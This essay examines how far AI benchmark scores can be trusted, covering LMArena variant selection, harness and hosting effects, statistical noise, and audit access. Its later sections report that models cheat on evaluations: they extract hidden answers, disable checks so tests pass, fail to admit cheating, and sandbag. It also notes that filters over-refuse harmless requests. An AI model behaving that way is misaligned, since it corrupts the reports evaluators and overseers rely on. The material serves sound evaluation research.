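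The model that people could download was different from the experimental version on LMArena. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed that it wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, thirty places lower. Neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally, so the fall in rank may make the gap look larger than it is.

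Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. That label by itself would not have told readers that Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena tightened its policy and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

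Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and said the uneven quality users saw was due to implementations that still needed to be stabilised (quoted in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*). In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reproduced in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

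Both accounts can be true, since LeCun described a choice of models and Al-Dahle denied training on the tests. LeCun's account matches what happened on LMArena. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason than Al-Dahle to protect Meta, and perhaps some reason to criticise it.

Maverick's GPQA score nevertheless passed Epoch's check. Its gap of 2.8 points is the largest in the developer's favour, but well within what chance could produce. If Meta had used a special variant for GPQA that scored three points higher than the released model, Epoch would most likely have missed it, because a gap had to reach about 5.5 points to count as significant for this model. Passing a rerun is compatible with LeCun's account as well as with an honest score. The LMArena result was exposed because the gap was much larger and the public weights let the site run the released model itself.

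### Picking the best of several variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much a developer could gain on LMArena by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to release these models or publish their scores.

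The advantage follows from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a developer tests n variants that are all equally able. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, and the highest of the n is the one with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected result is

expected best score = true score + cₙ × SE

where cₙ depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The best of ten equally able variants therefore scores about one and a half standard errors too high on average, even though each test was run properly.

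In the first section's GPQA Diamond example, A's standard error was about 2.5 points and B led by 5. Picking the best of ten variants of A would add nearly 4 points to A's score. If the variants' results had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be about 2.8 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

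LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of the study. It correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is only noise. Each copy's interval extends about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and 15 for the difference. But a developer can still benefit from noise if it may keep the higher score and drop the lower one. With a standard error of 11, the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

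The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. A summary box in the study gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the text gives about 50 points from 20, and these can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objected that the size came from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied. It estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That fits the formula if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes.

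LMArena's most important point is that voting continues after release. If a model's score is 11 points too high after its first 3,000 votes and the next 3,000 are unbiased, the combined score is about 5.5 points too high, and the error keeps shrinking with more votes. LMArena also announced that it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Together, these deal with luck fairly well, but headlines about a new leader usually appear in the first days, when the error is largest.

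Some of the gain from choosing the best-scoring variant is real. If one variant is better, choosing it improves the product, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That seems right, as long as the developer releases the variant that earned the score. In a criticism of LMArena's first reply, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that withholding the other scores encourages developers to game the site and hides useful information about how well they are doing. The leaderboard shows the same kind of entry for a developer whose 27 attempts had widely varying scores as for one whose single attempt did well.

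Open-weight developers may be at a disadvantage on LMArena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their training experiment, raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model and is weak evidence about real voters. It also said that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, though these laboratories may have had fewer models to enter.

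A rerun is a good check on this kind of luck because the chance error is different the second time. The lucky variant tends to score closer to its true level, which makes the published figure look too high. If the developers in Epoch's table had routinely published the best of ten attempts on GPQA, their scores should have been about 3 or 4 points higher than Epoch's. They were only about one point higher on average, which suggests that the developers did not routinely do this.

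### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Sometimes an outsider gets a very different result and cannot tell whose number is wrong. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while most rivals solved around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published a score of about 10% for the released o3, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported.

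The difference is too large to be due to chance. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power for each answer, or a different set of problems. An early version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and the version Epoch used had 290, according to Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). The released o3's score of 10% on the larger set is 29 problems. If that set included all 180 original problems, o3 solved at most 29 of them, or 16%. The new problems alone would then not account for the fall from 25%, and at least part of it must come from the model, the harness or the computing power.

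The model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the early version on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was a different model tuned for chat and product use, and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. OpenAI had given some warning of this. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the result at the launch to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that the December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's later score.

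OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested. But customers couldn't use that system, and 25% was the figure most people remembered from the launch. Epoch tested the released model instead, so its test was not strictly an independent rerun, but the result was more useful to a buyer.

OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark also made its own result harder to trust. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned it to write the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch held back a separate set for independent tests. None of this shows that OpenAI trained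 on the problems, but a score on questions that only the evaluator had seen would have been more convincing.

Epoch's results for o3-mini, a smaller model, also differed from OpenAI's. Epoch offered much the same explanations, and *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes it as admitting that it lacked "full insight into their methods". Outsiders can't explain such a gap until the developer publishes its settings, which can greatly affect the score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark and got 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

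### Benchmarks that never reach the report

Rerunning a test can expose a wrong score, a lucky run or a switched model if the gap between results is large enough, but it can't reveal a benchmark that the developer left out. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluation, drew this distinction in July 2024 in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. He wrote that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct", while the headline claims built on them often mislead.

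Chan's example was OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, which included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3 a few months earlier. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing four. An outsider who reran the six might have confirmed every score without learning how the models compared on the other four.

Accurate scores can also mislead when a developer compares its model with a weak one. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. By the time of the comparison, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which by Chan's count beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Rerunning the tests on Opus alone would not have exposed the problem, because someone also had to test GPT-4 Turbo. Chan did not think the mistake was large, since Opus seemed slightly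 better than any GPT-4 model in his own use.

Developers of open-weight models often copy their rivals' scores too. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on such models, found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight gave scores from rerunning the other models under one setup, as Mistral did for its early model Mistral 7B, and only eight included any test by a third party. When a rival's model was open-weight, the developer could have downloaded it and run it.

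Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were named by only one developer, and 38.5% were named for only one release. A reader who compares two announcements may therefore find hardly any tests in common. The count leaves out model cards, which usually contain more tests, so it describes the scores that developers chose to advertise.

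The choice of tests can change how far behind a model appears. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model about two months behind the leading American models, based on the benchmarks in its own technical report. The site Live in the Future reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put V4 eight months behind on a set of tests chosen in advance. The two estimates come from different tests, and CAISI's set included some meant to resist contamination, so the estimates could differ even if all of DeepSeek's scores are correct. The site therefore goes too far when it concludes that self-reported benchmarks inflate Chinese parity by a factor of four.

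CAISI could choose its own tests because it could run the model. Outsiders can do the same with any model they can download or query, and if they choose the tests before seeing any results, what the developer left out of its report no longer affects the ranking.

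## Why can two scores on the same benchmark mislead when set side by side?

Even when tests are chosen in advance, evaluators can run them differently. Two evaluators can therefore give one model the same questions, report their results accurately and still publish different scores. The differences are usually small on simple question-and-answer tests, as the reruns of GPQA Diamond showed, but they can be much larger when a model works through a long task with tools.

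### One bug, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark made from 500 real bugs in open-source software. Suppose one of them makes a program print very small numbers incorrectly. The evaluator gives the model the code and a description of the bug, and the model succeeds if its repaired code passes automated tests.

Evaluators word their prompts differently even on GPQA Diamond, where a prompt needs little more than a question and four answers. Epoch AI compared four testing programs and found different instructions and three different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). When it ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same setup varied by a similar amount.

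Even at a low temperature, a model's score on long tasks can change from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Reasoning effort also affects scores. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on a security test called ExploitBench, and later 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially for Sol.

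The harness gives the model tools for reading files, editing them and running the program. A model may find the faulty code in two steps with a good search tool, but use up its allowance on the wrong files with a poor one. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, or 75 of the 500 bugs. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

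The memory of the computer the model works on can also affect its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that need a lot of memory.

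Memory limits can favour one model over another. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing large data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

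Sometimes an evaluator can't run every task. Because of technical problems, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 bugs. A model that fixed 334 of those would score 70%, but its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Automated tests may accept a code fix that a programmer would reject. CAISI describes a case in which o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and passed by disabling the check. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or, as in tau-bench, to play a user who talks to the tested model. The choice of that second model can noticeably change the score.

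### The connection to the model

The harness communicates with the model through an interface. According to Epoch, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's Chat Completions. MiniMax (2025) explains that the common interface does not return a model's earlier reasoning to it in later requests. A model that had planned how to handle a user's request would have to work out the plan again at the next step. The 23-point difference is a developer's claim about its own product, but the explanation is plausible, and a similar problem appears in the ARC-AGI-3 results below.

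An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch ran GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosts, and the scores ranged from below 40% to around 80%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so that model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

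Epoch counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. A careful evaluator would notice most of these failures and get a smaller spread of scores. But Epoch also found that hosts served newer models worse than established ones, so an open-weight model is most likely to get an unfairly low score just after its release, when most people are comparing it with its rivals. Evaluators can avoid bad hosts by running the weights on their own machines, though setting up the software correctly takes work. For a closed model, the developer's own service is the obvious choice, but the developer may send some questions to a different model without saying so.

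### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games. The two Astra scores in the previous section came from the same set of games but different harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the day Astra launched.

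The harnesses differ in what information the model has from earlier moves. Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that a lever opens only the left-hand door. With the Standard harness, it will have this information on move 13 only if it wrote it in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
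|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in effort level as well as harness, because ARC Prize used the best result for each harness. At high effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 45.1 points. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but barely affects it with the Provider Adapter, where even the run without reasoning reached 96.7%. The run with the higher headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

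OpenAI put the 99.9% score in the opening summary of its launch post. News outlets, including The Next Web, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Both scores were accurate, but the 92-point gap between them overstated the improvement, which was 55 points when both models used the Standard harness.

Sol would also have done better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's launch, reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol's 7.8% came from a different set of games, so the 38.3% can't simply replace it in the comparison with Astra.

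### Does a cheated task count as solved?

Scoring can change a result just as much. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon from one set of test data. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates differ because METR used a different rule for each one to handle runs in which Sol cheated.

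METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
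| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those four tasks (three of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the last.

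Counting every case of cheating as a failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the interval then reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The standard method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Either of the other two methods would put it well ahead of Opus 4.6.

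Other models besides Sol do this too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its cybersecurity tests. All the models it analysed tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI used a language model to search for cheating, and the search may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

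Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit cheating to AISI, and more than half the time they did not describe what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

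Cheating raises a score only when it succeeds, and CAISI found in late 2025 that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, which added one point to its score. Cheating affected METR's result far more because the estimate for a strong model depends on a small number of long tasks. A reader who has only a closed model's safety report can't check the transcripts for cheating, so it matters whether the developer checked them and how it counted any cheating it found.

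### A five-point lead on 198 questions

Chance can produce a lead even when the setups are identical. Suppose model A scores 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and model B scores 80%. The simple method from the first section gives A's lead a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.8²), or about 3.8 points, and a 95% interval of −2.5 to +12.5 points, which includes zero.

Comparing the models question by question can reduce this error, but how much depends on where their results differ. In round numbers, A got 168 right and B got 158. The questions that both got right, or both got wrong, add nothing to the difference between the scores. What matters is how many questions only one of the models got right:

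SE of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Here b is the number of questions that only A got right, c is the number that only B got right, and n is the total. In this example A leads by b − c = 10 questions, but many values of b and c give that lead.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24 | 3.8 | −2.5 to 12.6 |
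| 20 | 10 | 2.7 | −0.3 to 10.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 8.7 |

All three rows produce the same two scores. In the first, the models' results are unrelated, so the error is the same as in the simple calculation. In the last, B correctly answered almost none of the questions A got wrong, and A's lead is statistically significant. Someone who sees only "85%" and "80%" can't tell which row applies.

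The middle row is the best guess. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. Here that would be 2.5 to 2.8 points, so A's lead would probably still fall just short of significance.

Asking each question several times would help further. Part of the error comes from which questions are in the test, and part from a model answering the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Wang found that the second part is usually larger once the comparison is paired, and averaging the repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a typical pair of models has to be about 11 points apart for the simple method to detect a difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it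 to between 2 and 4.

Safety reports seldom allow a paired comparison because they print only total scores. A developer that copied its rival's score can't make one either, because it never saw the rival's individual answers. Miller recommends that anyone who tests several models publish the differences between their scores, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between the models' results. With the correlation, a reader can calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors. Some reports lack even the information for the simple calculation. According to The Next Web, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that OpenAI's card for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test.

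Printed standard errors may also be too small. Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations understate them by 40 to 60%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the middle row's 2.7 points were understated by 40%, the true standard error would be 4.5 points, and the interval for A's lead would run from about −4 to +14. Epoch also found that a single model's scores on this same test ranged from 74% to 80%, a wider gap than A's five-point lead.

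### One harness for all, or each model's best setup?

Evaluators disagree about how to make a comparison fair. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. Epoch gives a more practical reason for a standard harness. Evaluators who adapt the harness to each model may fit it to the benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether the score is due to the model or the harness.

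OpenAI objects that a generic harness can disable something a model depends on. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex preserve. In its July experiment, the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI therefore recommends relying on tests that use its products' settings. The company benefits because those settings raise its scores, but it used documented features that any API customer can switch on.

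OpenAI is right that identical test conditions can favour one model. Suppose model A writes its plans in visible notes and model B keeps them in hidden reasoning. A test harness that saves only the notes preserves A's plans but discards B's. Testing each model in its best setup can also favour one model, because one developer may have put more work into its setup than the other.

A standard harness shows how models compare under one set of conditions, which is useful to a programmer who plans to swap models within the same software. Best-setup testing shows what each complete system can do, which is more useful to a customer choosing between finished products. It is also the better method for judging dangerous capabilities, because an attacker won't stick to a minimal harness. Epoch similarly recommends a standard harness for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding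 the limits of what AI can do.

Evaluators can also publish results from more than one test setup and label each. Terminal-Bench results list both the model and the agent software it ran in, as Epoch AI notes, and ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both its harnesses. If the same model leads in both setups, its lead doesn't depend on which one was used.

The gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5 seems to depend on the harness. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its software, about the same as Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Strands ran that test itself, so its result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's, though The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead of more than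 32 points may therefore disappear when each model has a harness that suits it. That wouldn't prove the two systems equally capable, because a test can't show which of two models is better when both score almost 100%.

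## What can outsiders check with the weights, and what by queries alone?

Anyone who can query a closed model can run it in their own test harness and compare it with rivals under the same conditions. Outsiders who have the weights can run further checks, mostly on what the model could do under conditions they haven't tried. Weights are less useful for judging a commercial service, because a downloaded model lacks the hosted version's filters and hidden instructions.

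| Claim to check | Queries through an API | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a task | Yes, for the model and its filters together | Yes, for the model alone, if the tester finds suitable settings |
| Best achievable performance | A lower limit | Usually a higher lower limit, because testers can train the model further |
| Absence of a capability | No proof, however many attempts fail | No proof, but failure after further training is stronger evidence |
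| Size and architecture | A few features, by inference | Yes |
| Training data | Fragments that the model repeats | Fragments that the model repeats |
| Behaviour of the deployed product | Yes, if the API behaves like the product | No |
| Stability over time | Only by repeating the test while the version is available | Yes, a saved copy doesn't change |

### Running a new test through an API

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether closed model B reads contracts better than open-weight model A. She writes 300 questions and answers that have never been online. A script sends each question to B's API with a dated version name and a fixed reasoning setting and token limit, and saves every reply. It then sends the same questions to A, running on her own machines or through a hosting company. She scores both sets of answers by the same rule and compares them question by question.

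She doesn't need B's weights for any of this, because a score is an average over answers, which the API supplies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found the same for another kind of average, the difference in how small classifiers treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while sending more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the program making the estimate was large enough.

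Safeguards can distort a test like the lawyer's. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 block a request, an older model takes over, as with Fable 5.2. For Fable 5, the older model is Opus 4.8, and the filters also cover chemistry. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic says that it tells users when the model switches and that more than 95% of sessions involve no switch.

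A science exam triggers the filters much more often. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The gap is about 74 of the 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. Fable 5 answered at most 124 questions itself and got about 110 right, so its accuracy on those was at least about 89%. A customer who leaves the fallback to Opus 4.8 on gets the 93%. To compare Fable 5's own skill with a rival's, it would be better to score both on the questions Fable 5 answered, though this leaves out much of the biology and chemistry.

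The harness can also affect how often a model refuses. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biology tasks, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one benchmark in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 mostly showed the reverse pattern. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's filters to keep blocking some harmless requests, fewer than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Opus 5's.

A developer can change a model's filters without changing its name. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic withdrew it and re-released it with an added cybersecurity filter. It scored 54.8% on software tasks, roughly 10 points lower than in June, while its results on other professional work barely changed. An outsider who compared a rival's new score with Fable 5's June score would be using a result that customers can no longer get.

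Providers also limit how many queries an account may send, and long agentic tests can cost tens of thousands of dollars, as ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra did. A provider's terms of use may forbid a test or leave unclear whether it is allowed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that users of Google's Gemini have to work out how the Gemini API terms, Google's wider API terms and a separate prohibited-use policy fit together.

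Testers who use the consumer website to see what ordinary users see may have more trouble. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, lists bot detection, blocked addresses, closed accounts and lawsuits among the risks. Testing through the API avoids some of these risks but may miss the effects of account memory, browsing context or filters that exist only in the consumer product. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes a safe harbour that would protect responsible testers from legal claims and account suspension. Companies could promise this protection in their terms without waiting for a law.

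An API also gives outsiders less information than the weights would. The reasoning of many closed models is hidden, so the lawyer may be unable to tell whether B misread a contract or ran out of tokens. Some tests are impossible when the model's word probabilities are hidden. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Through an API, the researcher may see only the model's first choice, perhaps "clothes", which doesn't show how the other two words compare. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the probability of a word the user chooses.

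The lawyer's questions also become less private once she sends them to B's developer. If the developer trains on user data, the next version's training data may include them. She can test A without this risk by running it on her own machines.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove inability

The lawyer's estimate of B's average score gets better as she adds questions. B's ceiling, the best performance anyone could get from it, is harder to measure. Let s(x) be B's success rate with setup x, where a setup includes the prompt, tools, effort and number of attempts. The ceiling is the highest s(x) over all possible setups. Someone who has tried k of them knows, apart from chance error, only that

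ceiling ≥ max( s(x₁), …, s(xₖ) )

A better result raises this lower limit. A failure leaves it where it was, because another prompt might work.

Outsiders can learn a little more by repeating a failed test. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. But this limit applies only to the prompt and tools used in those attempts. Even a 3% success rate may be too high for a dangerous task, because it gives the model about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

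Queries are therefore a good way to test a claim such as "B scores higher than A on these contracts with these settings", but a poor way to test a claim such as "B cannot do this".

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues made the case for deeper access in 2024. At that time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

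1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so query-based tests find only the failures that the testers' prompts happen to trigger.
2. Testers with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input or to the internal states would affect the output, which makes their search faster and uncovers other kinds of failure.
3. Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, and further training can bring it back.
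4. Internal states contain evidence about what a model knows that its answers may not show.
5. Information about the training data, methods and internal tests helps outsiders choose better tests and trace problems to their causes.
6. Developers can give auditors this access without much added risk of a leak.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that access to weights and documentation allows substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. It also warns that a weak audit can do harm by creating unjustified trust.

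A model has too many possible inputs to try them all. This is a serious problem for someone looking for a rare and dangerous failure, but a random sample of a few hundred tasks may be enough to estimate an average score. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends queries because they carry less risk for the developer, work for any architecture and show how a system would behave in practice. But it treats them as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

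Later work supports the claim about suppressed abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove a small model's knowledge of a hazardous field, then tried to bring it back. Specially designed prompts recovered only a little of the knowledge. Altering the model recovered most of it for seven of the eight methods, and further training was the most effective way to do this. The eighth method was more resistant, but the model it produced could barely write fluent text. The further training was brief, which suggests that the knowledge had been there all along. Someone limited to queries would probably have concluded that it was gone.

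A model might also deliberately underperform in a test. In an exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably tell which models were doing this, but further training restored those models' full performance.

The premise about internal states is the weakest, because the methods for reading them are immature. Goyal and colleagues tested one such method on four open-weight language models by training a small program, called a probe, to tell the models' lies from honest replies. They measured how often the probe scored a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

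The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no internal states, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one layer of internal states, and 0.98 with both advantages. So the internal states contained useful evidence that even thirty times as many examples did not fully replace, though almost all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. An auditor who relied on the 0.98 would be too confident, because on kinds of lies that the probe hadn't seen in training, such as a model denying that it knew an answer, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. The probe may have partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is present in only some kinds of lying.

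Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three protections: an API that runs the auditors' analyses without letting the weights out, a secure room at the company where auditors could work, and contracts that punish leaks. They acknowledge that designing an API both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved research problem. All three protections apply only to auditors the company admits, so the general public would still not get deeper access.

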